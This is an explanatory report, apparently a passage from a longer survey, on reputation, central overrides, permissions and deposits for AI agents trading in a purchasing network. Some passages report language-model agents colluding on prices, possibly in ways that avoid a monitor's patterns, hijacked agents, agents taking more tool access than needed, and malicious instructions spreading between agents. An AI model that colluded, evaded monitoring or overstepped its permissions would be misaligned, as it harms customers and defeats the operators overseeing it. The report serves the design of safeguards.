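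Jlassi and colleagues' tests partly support tracking each source's record, though they didn't test the ban on carry-over separately. On a synthetic benchmark, the full method wrongly replaced or kept a value in 12.7% of the conflicts it decided when the correct value was available. With every source's trust fixed at 0.5, this error rate rose to 15.5%, and the software settled 33% of cases instead of 58%.

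How the work was checked also matters. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate "reputation card" for each kind of task, which also records how strict the checks were. In the paper's example, a client needs a security audit of a financial program handling $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, and ten security tasks that were checked by automated scanners. The other has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate on the audits, all of which were reviewed by experts. A single score would probably favour the first agent, but the cards favour the second because debugging doesn't count and expert review counts for more than a scan. The paper reports no experiments and leaves open how to measure the strength of a check.

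### Credentials in place of one number

A buyer can apply its own standards more easily if sellers carry detailed references. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose replacing a single reputation score with a portfolio of signed credentials. Each credential is a statement by another agent or organisation about one ability in one context. The issuer signs it digitally, so a buyer can check who made it and whether anyone has altered it. A buyer that wants a legal document translated could search for agents with a credential for that work from an AI consortium it respects.

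Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as a private threshold that each client sets for a particular task. Like AWS, they would limit less trusted agents more tightly, for example by capping the value of their transactions.

Some researchers doubt that central registries of agents' skills and past work can serve a worldwide market, and argue for decentralised market hubs where agents bid for tasks. They also warn that a central agent coordinating many others is a single point of failure and may be too slow to keep up. These arguments are about very large open networks, but the four companies in the purchasing network could easily share a registry.

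Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can improve its record of completed tasks by accepting only easy ones. A credential is better than a bare history in this respect because it shows a buyer what kind of work was praised, such as bulk medical supply. But a valid signature doesn't make what a credential says true, and the wholesaler has no reason to show buyers an unfavourable reference. Buyers must also decide which issuers to believe. If most of them choose the same few consortia, those consortia will have much of the power of a central scorer.

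### A shared record with private scoring

ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum, is a working attempt to share feedback without a central scorer. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record kept on many computers so that no single operator can rewrite it. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025 and expected most scoring to take place outside the blockchain. The system went live on 29 January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that by 13 May the system held more than 150,000 pieces of feedback on three blockchains, much of it written by coordinated fake identities.

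The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a lasting number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry holds feedback. The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the main networks they studied.

Each piece of feedback contains a number, which can be negative, and up to two free-form labels for what the number measures. The hospital group could post 50 with the label "bulk orders filled", and the care homes could post 100 with "small orders filled". A linked file can add details such as proof of payment. The registry rejects feedback from an agent's own owner or operators. Reviewers can withdraw their feedback, but the entry stays visible, marked as withdrawn. Anyone can attach a reply, so a seller can show that it paid a refund.

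A later draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* leaves most of the judging to readers. They can filter feedback by reviewer and by label on the blockchain, while more complex scoring is meant to happen elsewhere. The draft also offers a simple average, but warns that averaging over all reviewers invites fake feedback. The documentation for a current software library, Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, says a summary request must name the reviewers to include. A care home could therefore request an average of feedback only from twelve other care homes it knows.

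That freedom leaves readers to interpret the feedback themselves. A value of 200 might mean milliseconds, dollars or something else. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, a website for browsing the registry, counts only approved labels and values from 0 to 100. It gives an agent with no qualifying feedback a score of 0, whereas TRAVOS would start the same agent at 0.5. Both are reasonable ways to score an empty record, but a new agent might find work under only one of them.

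Small buyers may not want to write their own scoring rule. If most of them use one popular website and copy its scores, that website becomes a central scorer in practice, although buyers can still switch to another.

### What learning alone costs

The main drawback of local judgement is the time it takes. Suppose 50 buyers each place one order a week with a seller that fails 30% of its orders. A buyer that wants 20 orders before deciding must wait 20 weeks and will see about six failures, or about 300 across all the buyers. If the buyers pooled honest reports and the seller treated them all alike, they would have data on 100 orders after two weeks, with about 30 failures.

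Separate scores for each domain make the wait longer, because each score draws on fewer orders. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are vulnerable at first, while gathering evidence. They suggest carrying ratings over from earlier sessions or basing the starting score on the risks of an agent's role. Chishti and colleagues suggest larger deposits, trial tasks or restricted early work.

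Witness reports shorten the wait but bring back part of the problem that local judgement was meant to avoid. A buyer has to find witnesses that have dealt with the seller, and it can't know which are reliable until it has acted on their advice. Witnesses may also have little incentive to answer. The hospital group, for example, gains nothing by warning a competitor.

Having each agent judge for itself also multiplies the work. In Li and colleagues' system, an agent that passes work to a peer also checks the result, and the checker can be a language model that costs money to run. If 1,000 agents all dealt with one another, they would need 999,000 ratings instead of 1,000 central scores. Most agents deal with far fewer partners, but a seller with 50 customers would still be assessed 50 times. A customer that found the seller dishonest could not stop it from selling to the other 49.

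## The case for local decisions under a limited central override

Supporters of a mixed arrangement would leave routine decisions to the buyers and give a central body limited power to override them. In the purchasing network, the hospital group and the care homes would each decide whether to order from the wholesaler's agent. The platform operator could block the agent, but only under conditions that all four companies had accepted beforehand.

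If the conditions for a central override are too loose, the operator ends up judging every agent, and the arrangement becomes central scoring. Conditions that are too strict prevent the operator from intervening as harm spreads, even when it could stop it.

### Who has the power to step in

The three settings in the framework that Reid and colleagues wrote at Australia's Gradient Institute also determine who can act against an agent.

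| Setting | Example | Who can act | What an override can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | A company's internal help-desk agents | The organisation, against any agent | A management decision |
| Several organisations share a framework | The purchasing network | Each organisation, against its own agents; the framework's operator, on dealings between them | A power written into the shared terms |
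| Nobody governs the whole | Agents that meet on the open web | Each organisation, against its own agents | Nothing that binds everyone, only warnings and refusals to deal |

A company can wrongly believe that it can stop every agent in its system. If a customer sends its own agent to the company's service portal, the system now includes an agent that the company can't stop, even though it still controls all the others.

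In a shared framework, the agreement binds the companies and can, for example, require a seller to withdraw a colluding agent. The operator can also act on an agent directly through the framework's infrastructure, such as the identity register and the message channels. On the open web, a general halt would have to work across registries and marketplaces run by different operators. Reid and colleagues note that no standards body has brought these operators together, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for interrupting everyone's business. The mixed position is therefore mainly a proposal for shared frameworks.

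### Four conditions for an override

A central body has a good case for overriding a local decision when the harm falls on others, it has evidence that the local judge lacks, waiting would be harmful, and it can reverse the override.

A buyer or seller weighs its own losses, so it has little reason to stop misconduct that hurts somebody else. For example, if sellers' agents learn to collude by matching one another's price rises, the sellers earn more at their customers' expense. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and others on German petrol stations. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing software, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate.

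*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether central enforcement can prevent collusion. Pairs of language-model agents ran competing firms that chose how much of two goods to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could collude by dividing the goods between them. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and a program that watched for collusion and punished it. Punishments rose from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and then to a temporary suspension from the market. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rules, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with enforcement.

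That is strong evidence that enforcement works better than a written rule, but the program looked for much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, such as each firm specialising in one good. Agents might have learned to avoid those patterns while keeping prices high in some other way. The firms' average total profit did fall by about 16% from the runs without rules, but the fines may account for part of that.

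The condition about evidence is harder to meet than it looks, because seeing patterns across many companies doesn't make an operator the better judge. Banks have the same problem when criminals spread money across accounts at several banks. In *Project Hertha*, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, tested what a payment system's view of all the banks could add. They used artificial data on 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions, according to Finextra's *Bank of England tests AI to spot real time payment fraud*.

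BIS reports that the payment system found 39% of the illicit accounts and the banks found 44% when each worked alone. When the banks also used the payment system's findings, they caught 12% more illicit accounts than they did alone. The improvement was 26% for previously unseen patterns of crime, according to FinTech Global's *BoE AI project spots 12% more fraud in payment data*.

A payment system that overruled the banks would have given the decision to the party less able to judge. The gain came from sharing its findings with the banks. A central body should therefore share what it knows first, and override local decisions only when sharing is too slow or the recipients have no reason to act. It also needs their help in confirming past cases, because the payment system's methods worked far better when BIS trained them on confirmed cases. On a trading platform, many of those confirmations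 would have to come from buyers.

Waiting is risky when harm grows faster than companies can respond. Reid and colleagues describe a scenario in which a compromised tool plants malicious instructions in the agents that use it. Those agents pass them on, and within hours the instructions are running at dozens of companies. Each company may see only a small oddity in its own logs. But a platform can make waiting safer by having large orders take effect only after a cooling-off period, so that buyers have time to cancel them and the operator has less need to intervene.

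An operator can easily lift a short block, but lifting it doesn't always repair the damage. The care homes could run out of gloves during a two-day block, and the wholesaler could lose a customer for good. The operator should therefore judge whether a block is reversible more by what happens to the people who depend on the agent than by how quickly it can restore the agent's credentials.

The table applies the four conditions to three cases.

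| Case | Does the harm fall on others? | Does the centre know more? | Is waiting costly? | Can the centre undo a block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler's agent half-fills large orders | Partly: other bulk buyers may lose | No: the hospital group counts the boxes | Not very | Partly: the care homes need gloves |
| Sellers' agents match price rises | Yes: customers pay | Yes | Somewhat | Mostly |
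| An agent spreads malicious instructions | Yes | Yes | Very | Mostly, if the block is short |

The wholesaler's agent is a poor candidate for an override. The operator would do better to give other bulk buyers the hospital group's delivery counts and let them decide. The case for an override is strongest for the agent that spreads malicious instructions, because no single company can see the whole problem or wait for the others to notice it.

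### Blocking without vouching

An asymmetric override limits the central body further by letting it restrict agents but not force anyone to trust them. An agent can trade with a buyer only if the central body hasn't blocked it and the buyer accepts it. When the central body lifts a block, each buyer still decides whether to resume dealing with the agent.

Without this limit, the operator could order the hospital theatre, which needs a seller to be 99% reliable, to deal with one that is only 89% reliable. The hospital would then bear losses that the operator would not. The limit also reduces what an attacker gains by taking over the central body. The attacker could cut off honest sellers but couldn't make buyers accept a dishonest one. That would still be serious, because blocking all of a seller's rivals leaves buyers with little choice.

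Letting either of two parties block an agent stops more bad agents but also blocks more sound ones. Suppose buyers block 80% of bad agents and 5% of sound ones, while the operator, judging independently, blocks 50% of bad agents and 2% of sound ones. Together they miss 10% of bad agents, compared with 20% for buyers alone, but they block 6.9% of sound agents, compared with 5%. In a network of 1,000 agents, ten of them bad, the override stops one more bad agent and blocks about 19 more sound ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the bad agent would do and how much harm each wrong block causes.

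### How sure the central body must be

Let *p* be the probability that an agent is harmful, *H* the harm that a block would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the block if it isn't. Leaving the agent running costs *pH* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

Suppose a block would prevent $50,000 of harm. If pausing a sound agent would cost $5,000, a pause makes sense once *p* exceeds 5,000/55,000, or about 9%. If revoking its credentials would cost $200,000, revocation makes sense only once *p* exceeds 200,000/250,000, or 80%. An operator that puts *p* at 30% should therefore pause the agent and investigate. Even above 80%, revocation is better than a pause only if it prevents enough additional harm to justify its extra cost.

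All four conditions affect this calculation. A buyer that would suffer only $5,000 of the $50,000 harm, and would lose $5,000 by stopping, should stop only when the risk reaches 50%, whereas an operator that counts everyone's losses should act at 9%. If the operator has evidence that the buyer lacks, that evidence changes *p*. Urgency raises *H* because more of the harm will happen before anyone else can act. A block that the operator can easily undo has a lower *C*.

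*H* includes only the harm that nobody else would prevent, so good local judgement reduces the need for an override. If buyers would notice the problem in time to avoid $40,000 of the losses, *H* falls to $10,000 and the threshold for a pause rises to 33%.

A fixed threshold does not account for these differences. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a layered system in which a central layer forecasts the risk that each agent will turn malicious. When that risk exceeds a threshold, set at 0.7 in the experiments, the system restricts the agent's part in upcoming tasks and opens an arbitration process. Under the formula, 0.7 is the right threshold only when a wrong block does about 2.3 times as much harm as a correct one prevents, and it is much too high for the $5,000 pause.

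The formula also needs accurate probabilities. Hu and colleagues tested their forecasts on six kinds of attack, using a measure that balances missed attacks against false alarms. The forecasts beat two existing methods by an average of 15.0% and 16.6%. But that measure doesn't show whether 70% of agents given a forecast of 0.7 turn out to be malicious, and forecasts can rank agents well while still overstating or understating the risk.

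### Combining central and local evidence

When a buyer and the operator hold different evidence, they can combine it using odds. Suppose the care homes put the chance that an agent is harmful at 2%, which is odds of 2 to 98. The operator then sees a jump in disputes that is ten times more likely if the agent is harmful than if it is sound. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 20 to 98, so the probability becomes 20/118, or about 17%.

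Counting agents gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 agents like this one, 20 are harmful and 980 are sound. If 30% of the harmful agents and 3% of the sound ones show such a jump, about 6 harmful agents and 29 sound ones will show it, so about 17% of the agents with the jump are harmful.

That is high enough to justify the $5,000 pause, which the local estimate of 2% was not, but far too low to justify revocation. About five of every six agents the operator pauses on this evidence will be sound, so the pause has to be cheap.

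Another buyer may reach a different answer from the same central evidence. If the hospital group has counted several half-empty deliveries and puts the risk at 60%, the jump in disputes raises its estimate to 94%. The operator can help both buyers by telling them how strong its evidence is, so each can combine it with what it already knows.

The multiplication fails when both sides have counted the same evidence. Suppose the care homes put the risk at 0.2% and raised it to 2% after hearing of a complaint from the hospital group. If the operator's evidence is that same complaint, they have learned nothing new and their estimate should stay at 2%. Multiplying the odds again would count the complaint twice, raising the estimate to 17% and triggering a pause. To prevent this, the operator should pass on where its evidence came from as well as its conclusion, so that buyers can leave out anything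 they have already used.

Two judges can also make the same mistake even when their records are separate. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the buyer's checker and the operator's monitor run on similar models, both might misread the same innocent behaviour, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

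### An experiment with three arrangements

Direct comparisons of central, distributed and hybrid control are rare. In 2025, Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee presented what they believed was the first such comparison for systems of language-model agents, *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, at the International Conference on AI Research (ICAIR).

A team of three agents answered 50 reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. One agent classified the question, another found relevant text and drafted an answer, and the third edited the draft. In the central version, a single check examined the final answer. In the distributed version, each agent checked its own work and could try again if it failed. In the hybrid version, the system's confidence and preset rules determined when checks ran. A language model graded the results from 0 to 1.

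| Measure | Central | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Transparency | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Task completion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Relevance of answers | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Confidence in retrieved text | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Average time per question | 22.0 seconds | 102.4 seconds | 20.87 seconds |

The distributed version explained its reasoning more clearly but took almost five times as long. The hybrid version was about a second faster than the central one, probably because it skipped some checks when it was confident in the text it had found. It also had the lowest task completion score, although a gap of 0.04 or 0.05 on 50 questions could easily be chance. The hybrid version had the same transparency score as the central one, so the figures support Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee's conclusion that distributed and hybrid systems leave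 clearer reasoning steps only for the distributed version.

The experiment provides little evidence about overrides. No agent was set up to misbehave, and in the distributed version the agents checked themselves instead of one another. The experiment mainly measured what different placements of quality checks cost.

Research on how agents divide up tasks doesn't show a general advantage for hybrids either. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), hybrid teams had a coordination overhead of 515%, compared with 285% for centrally run teams, and did not differ significantly in performance. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes the middle ground between central and decentralised coordination as little studied under matched conditions. For now, the case for a limited override rests more on the reasoning behind the four conditions than on tests of hybrid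 systems.

### Keeping the power limited

Critics object that emergency powers tend to widen. People blame an operator for fraud it failed to stop, but few notice the honest sales it prevented, so the operator has a reason to intervene more often. The blocking rule doesn't remove this incentive, because the operator supplies the estimates. If it raises its estimate of the harm from $50,000 to $500,000, the threshold for a $5,000 pause drops from 9% to 1%. An operator that sells goods on its own platform would also have a motive to block competitors.

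One reply is to give every block an expiry date. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, a suspended firm returned to the market automatically after a fixed number of rounds. The operator then has to justify extending a block, rather than the agent's owner having to argue for lifting it. An expiry date achieves little if the operator can keep renewing the block on the same evidence, so the rules should require new evidence for each renewal or cap the block's total length.

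Published criteria limit when the operator can act. In the same experiment, a public file listed every permitted sanction and the steps leading to it, and the enforcement program could do nothing else. The program mostly issued warnings and fines. It imposed 12 suspensions and rejected 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious behaviour hadn't lasted long enough. Software can evidently hold an enforcer to a narrow rule, but whoever writes the rule can still widen it.

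Reid and colleagues want the triggers for some automatic halts kept secret, because agents could learn to stay just below published ones. A platform could still publish the permitted reasons for an override, how long it may last and who may order it, and show the exact triggers only to an outside reviewer.

Regular review can also show whether the operator is using its power too freely, even when no owner appeals. If the operator pauses agents only when the risk is above 9%, over many cases more than 9% of the paused agents should prove harmful on investigation. If only 2% do, the operator is overestimating the risk or ignoring its own threshold. The reviewer should also compare the operator's estimates of harm with the losses in similar past cases, since an inflated *H* would lower the threshold. An operator that acts only in the most blatant cases would leave many other harmful agents running,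 so a high proportion of harmful agents among those paused doesn't prove good judgement.

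## The case for permissions and guarantees instead of scores

Central, local and mixed scoring all depend on judging an agent correctly. Supporters of permissions and guarantees plan for everyone misjudging it. The wholesaler's agent could still have a score of 0.96 over its whole history after failing ten of its last 20 orders. If the hospital group's purchasing agent can't pay more than $500 for an order, the group can lose at most $500 on an order that never arrives, whatever the seller's score.

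This argument is most persuasive on the open web, where evidence about a stranger's agent builds up slowly and, as Reid and colleagues point out, a hostile agent can easily stage it. They advise treating every such agent as a possible adversary. A company that does this can restrict its own agent to a narrow job or rely on shared public services such as identity registries, which are still immature.

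### Six grounds for relying on an agent

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six mechanisms that agent protocols use to establish trust. The last column of the table applies each one to the wholesaler's agent.

| Mechanism | What the buyer relies on | Main weakness | Effect on the half-filled orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Signed credentials, usually from a third party | They can lag behind the agent's behaviour | Identifies the company behind the agent |
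| Claim | The agent's description of itself | Nobody has checked it | None |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what a program did | The program may have done the wrong thing | Confirms that the agent marked the order complete |
| Stake | A deposit that misconduct forfeits | It pays out only after the harm | Compensates the hospital group if it can prove the shortfall |
| Reputation | Ratings and past outcomes | It builds slowly and others can fake it | Warns other bulk buyers once the hospital group reports |
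| Constraint | Technical limits on what an agent can do | They also block useful actions | Limits the money at risk |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough. For example, a deposit deters misconduct only if someone can detect it, and proofs can supply some of the evidence. They would use proofs and deposits to control high-impact actions, apply hard limits to every agent built on a language model, and treat reputation as a supplement. They base their conclusion on an analysis of protocol designs and ran no experiments.

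### Narrow permissions and zero trust

The principle of least privilege gives an agent only the access its current task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the task instead of to the agent's lasting identity, and requiring explicit authorisation for anything more. The haulier's booking agent could then see the address for one delivery but not the hospital group's other orders, and would lose that access once the delivery was complete. Narrow access also gives attackers fewer openings. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) argue in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that each new capability adds something to attack.

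Zero-trust architecture applies this principle to a whole computer network. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described it in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020). Older networks checked people and programs at the boundary and then trusted them inside. Under zero trust, a system checks each request for access, even from inside the organisation, and permission to use one resource doesn't carry over to another. One component decides whether to allow the request and another enforces the decision.

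The first component makes its decision with what NIST calls a trust algorithm. This can be a list of conditions that a request must meet, or a weighted score that must exceed a threshold set for the resource. It can also take past behaviour into account, and NIST says that ideally it should. For example, if an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day opens more than 100, the system may send an alert. An algorithm that evaluated each request separately could miss this, because the employee has permission to open all of the records.

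Zero trust therefore differs from trust scoring only in degree. In a zero-trust system, a high score helps an agent get a particular kind of access for a limited time, whereas the sample policy in Microsoft's toolkit allowed a top-scoring agent to do everything.

NIST wrote its principles for work inside an organisation or with partners. It says they don't cover anonymous members of the public, on whom an organisation can't impose its policies. The principles therefore suit the four companies in the purchasing network better than strangers on the open web. A company dealing with strangers can still limit its own agent and guard its own data.

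### What a $500 cap does

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) explains why agents need spending limits. An agent making a small purchase can't wait for the usual procurement process, but a company card with no limit would be unacceptable. A cap lets the agent buy small things quickly without exposing the whole account.

A cap on each order doesn't limit the number of orders. A thousand bad purchases at $500 each would cost $500,000, and an agent can place them much faster than a person can. The hospital group therefore also needs a limit on total spending over a set period.

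*AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) combines the two limits in a prototype bank for agents, which runs as a program on a blockchain. The program checks every payment against both limits and a list of permitted recipients. This avoids the failure described earlier, in which a purchasing agent checked its authority only at the start of a negotiation.

Suppose an attacker takes control of the agent, and the owner withdraws its authority after a time *T*. If the agent may spend *A* in each period of length *w*, the loss can't exceed the money in the account or

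*A* × (⌈*T*/*w*⌉ + 1),

whichever is smaller. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The formula adds one because the attack may begin just before an allowance resets, which lets the attacker use both the old allowance and the new one. The same limit applies if the agent makes bad purchases without being attacked.

The table compares two ways to allow about $7,000 of spending a week.

| Allowance | Maximum loss if the owner takes 3 days to act | Maximum loss if the owner takes 10 days |
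|---|---|---|
| $7,000 a week | $14,000 | $21,000 |
| $1,000 a day | $4,000 | $11,000 |

The daily allowance limits the loss more tightly, but the agent can't save up unused allowance for a large order. If each order is also capped at $500, buying $20,000 of gloves would take 40 orders over 20 days. Splitting orders also causes problems with card payments. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent payments, notes that card networks are a poor fit for frequent small purchases because they authorise each payment separately.

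A cap limits what the buyer pays, which may be much less than its total loss. In the earlier example, a failed order cost a hospital theatre $9,900 in cancelled operations, nearly 20 times the cap. The cap also protects only the buyer that sets it. If the wholesaler's agent cheats 50 customers on one $500 order each, it still takes up to $25,000.

### Proofs, deposits and delayed payment

Proofs work best when the whole task is digital, because they can't verify physical facts such as how many gloves are in a box. Secure hardware can confirm which program ran, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation followed a rule without revealing the data. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a signed mandate records what the user authorised, including any spending cap. Hu and Rong point out that the mandate proves authorisation but doesn't show that the agent made a sensible choice.

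Deposits give the company behind an agent a financial reason to keep its promises. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an agent's provider writes each promise as a rule that software can check, such as a ban on payments above a certain amount. The provider then locks up money to back it. The provider's software logs the agent's actions and stores digital fingerprints of the log on a blockchain, which makes later changes to the log detectable.

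A user who finds a broken promise files a claim and posts a bond. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, which applies the rule. If the agent broke the promise, or the provider can't produce a matching log, the user gets the bond back plus a fixed payout. If the claim fails, the provider gets the bond.

On three benchmarks, the system detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. The figure rose to 79.8% when the agents' software recorded users' approvals and other important facts in a structured form. The false-positive rates were 6.7% and 7.4%.

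These rates affect how large a payout must be to deter cheating. Suppose a provider gains $1,000 by breaking a promise and keeps the money even if caught. Cheating then loses money on average only if the payout exceeds about $1,570 at a detection rate of 63.6%, or about $1,250 at 79.8%. Real payouts would have to be higher, because some victims won't file claims and a dishonest provider can choose violations that the log doesn't reveal. But higher payouts make false positives more expensive for honest providers.

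The system can enforce only rules that software can check against the log. The hospital group could therefore claim for a half-filled order only if both companies had agreed to accept a separate record, such as the group's own count at the loading dock.

Delayed payment deals with this case more directly. The platform could hold the hospital group's money until staff have counted the boxes, so the wholesaler's agent would gain nothing by marking a half-filled order complete. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests this and a penalty for violations, but leaves the details to later work. But honest sellers would wait longer for their money, and a dishonest buyer could claim that boxes were missing. Delaying payment also can't reverse some harms, such as a leak of patient records.

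Like scores, deposits and bans depend on verified identity to stop a penalised agent from returning under a new name. Reid and colleagues report that technical standards for agent identity exist, but that no widely trusted body issues the credentials. They compare this gap with the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates. Registration alone achieves little. On the three blockchains Xiong and colleagues studied, only 3% to 15% of registered agents had a valid description file with at least one working service. The purchasing network avoids the problem because its operator already keeps a register of the four companies' agents.

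### Why supporters of scoring are not convinced

Supporters of scoring reply that nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent should be allowed to do. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) accept that handwritten rules worked well enough for programs with limited functions, but argue that such rules can't cover agents that handle many kinds of task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that the person giving the instructions may also know little about security. Agents don't reliably limit themselves either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test across 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a tool with more access than they needed in over 30% of cases.

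One response is to have a language model write new rules for each task, as Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Sapien*. The model receives only the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, so an attacker can't influence it through a malicious email or web page. If the user asks the agent to refund someone who sent money last week, the rules require the agent to read the transaction history first. The agent can then send money only to a person and in an amount that appear in that history.

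The researchers checked whether a fully hijacked agent could still carry out each attack under the rules. The rules blocked 93–95% of attacks on one benchmark and 62–85% on another with longer tasks. On the longer tasks, they blocked about twice as many attacks as a simple list of permitted tools. The rules lowered the agents' task completion rate by only a few percentage points. This substantially weakens the objection that useful permissions are impossible to write, although at least 15% of attacks on the longer tasks remained possible. A vague request can also produce rules that are too broad.

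Even perfect permissions wouldn't determine which supplier the hospital group should use. The group has authorised its agent to order from the wholesaler, but the agent still has to choose among sellers that all meet the rules, and it needs some record of their past deliveries to do that.

Tight limits also remove much of an agent's value. Reid and colleagues consider such limits suitable for straightforward work, such as processing documents or answering standard customer questions, but acknowledge that they make an agent far less general. For example, an agent that can buy only from an approved list can't find a new supplier during a glove shortage.

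Reviewers need scores as well, because they can't examine every agent. In the earlier network of 1,000 agents, about 25 scored below 0.80, including about nine of the ten bad agents. A reviewer with time for 25 cases could find those nine or so by starting with the lowest scores, whereas a random choice of 25 would usually include no bad agents. If scores only set the order of review, a mistaken score wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't stop a sound agent from working.

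Hu and Rong give reputation a similar role. They would use it to rank agents, set rate limits and decide which work to check, but never as the only condition for access. Their proposal has four tiers, with stronger safeguards for more harmful actions.

| Tier | Typical actions | Main safeguards | Role of reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Public queries and drafts | Read-only access and rate limits | Can guide the choice of agent but can't block access |
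| T1 | Small, reversible payments | Signed authorisation, narrow permissions and a small deposit | A minimum score helps lift the caps on new agents |
| T2 | Actions with serious consequences | Fresh verification for each transaction and a deposit based on the worst-case loss | Ranks agents that already qualify |
| T3 | Critical or life-critical actions | Human oversight, backup agents or multiple approvals, and organisational insurance | One check among many |

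The deposits at T2 could exclude small suppliers. A wholesaler whose failure could cancel operations at 20 theatres, at $9,900 each, would have to deposit $198,000 before selling to them. Hu and Rong acknowledge that large deposits favour wealthy companies and could concentrate the market.

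## Does pooling reports lead to better judgements?

Permissions limit the harm a bad choice can do, but a buyer still has to choose among sellers. Supporters of a central score expect buyers to choose better when they pool their reports, while supporters of local scores expect pooling to hide the differences between buyers. Researchers have studied the question in simulations since the early 2000s and, more recently, in experiments with language-model agents. Several of these tests compare a reputation system with no reputation system, so they can't show whether pooled reports are better than a buyer's own experience.

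### How EigenTrust combines ratings

EigenTrust, a reputation scheme for file-sharing networks, gives each user a single score. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina based this score on the assumption that users who supply good files are also likely to rate others honestly.

Each user first subtracts the number of bad downloads from the number of good ones for every supplier, counting any negative result as zero. The user then divides each result by the sum of all the results to get a rating. For example, a user might have had 30 good downloads and 2 bad ones from one supplier, 10 good and 3 bad from another, and 2 good and 9 bad from a third. The results are 28, 7 and 0, which give ratings of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Because each user's ratings add up to 1, nobody can gain influence by giving enormous ratings.

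The system then adds up the ratings each user receives, weighting each rating by the rater's score. Those scores also depend on ratings, so the system starts everyone with an equal score and repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

In an example network of three users, A rates only B, B splits its rating equally between A and C, and C rates only A.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
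| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Settled | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Once the scores settle, another round doesn't change them. A receives half of B's 0.4 and all of C's 0.2, which makes 0.4. B receives all of A's 0.4, and C receives half of B's 0.4. B has only one rater but scores as high as A, because that rater has a high score. A long random walk that chose each next user in proportion to the ratings would also spend 40% of its time at A, 40% at B and 20% at C.

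The full method adds a fixed share for users whom the network trusts from the start, such as its designers. If *cᵢⱼ* is user *i*'s rating of user *j*, and *tᵢ* is user *i*'s current score, the new score of user *j* is

*tⱼ* = (1 − *a*) × Σ *cᵢⱼtᵢ* + *a* × *pⱼ*.

The sum runs over all raters *i*. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the fixed share, and *pⱼ* is user *j*'s portion of it. With three trusted users, each gets one third and everyone else gets zero. If A is the only trusted user in the example and *a* is 0.2, the scores settle at about 0.47 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.15 for C. The fixed share guarantees that the scores settle and limits what a group can gain by rating only its own members. A user who gives no positive ratings is treated as trusting the same starting group.

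EigenTrust produces one score per user without needing a central computer. Several randomly assigned users calculate each score, and a majority vote resolves any disagreement. In a simulated network of 1,000 users, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. But a central authority still has to choose which users to trust at the start, and Kamvar and colleagues stress that none of these users may belong to a malicious group.

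The scores would be awkward to use in the purchasing network because they are relative. They add up to 1 across the network, so the average among 1,000 agents is 0.001, and a care home can't compare a score like that with its threshold of 0.75. Even if every seller were bad, one of them would have the highest score. Subtracting bad outcomes from good ones also favours sellers with many orders, and counting negative totals as zero makes a seller with a terrible record look the same as a stranger.

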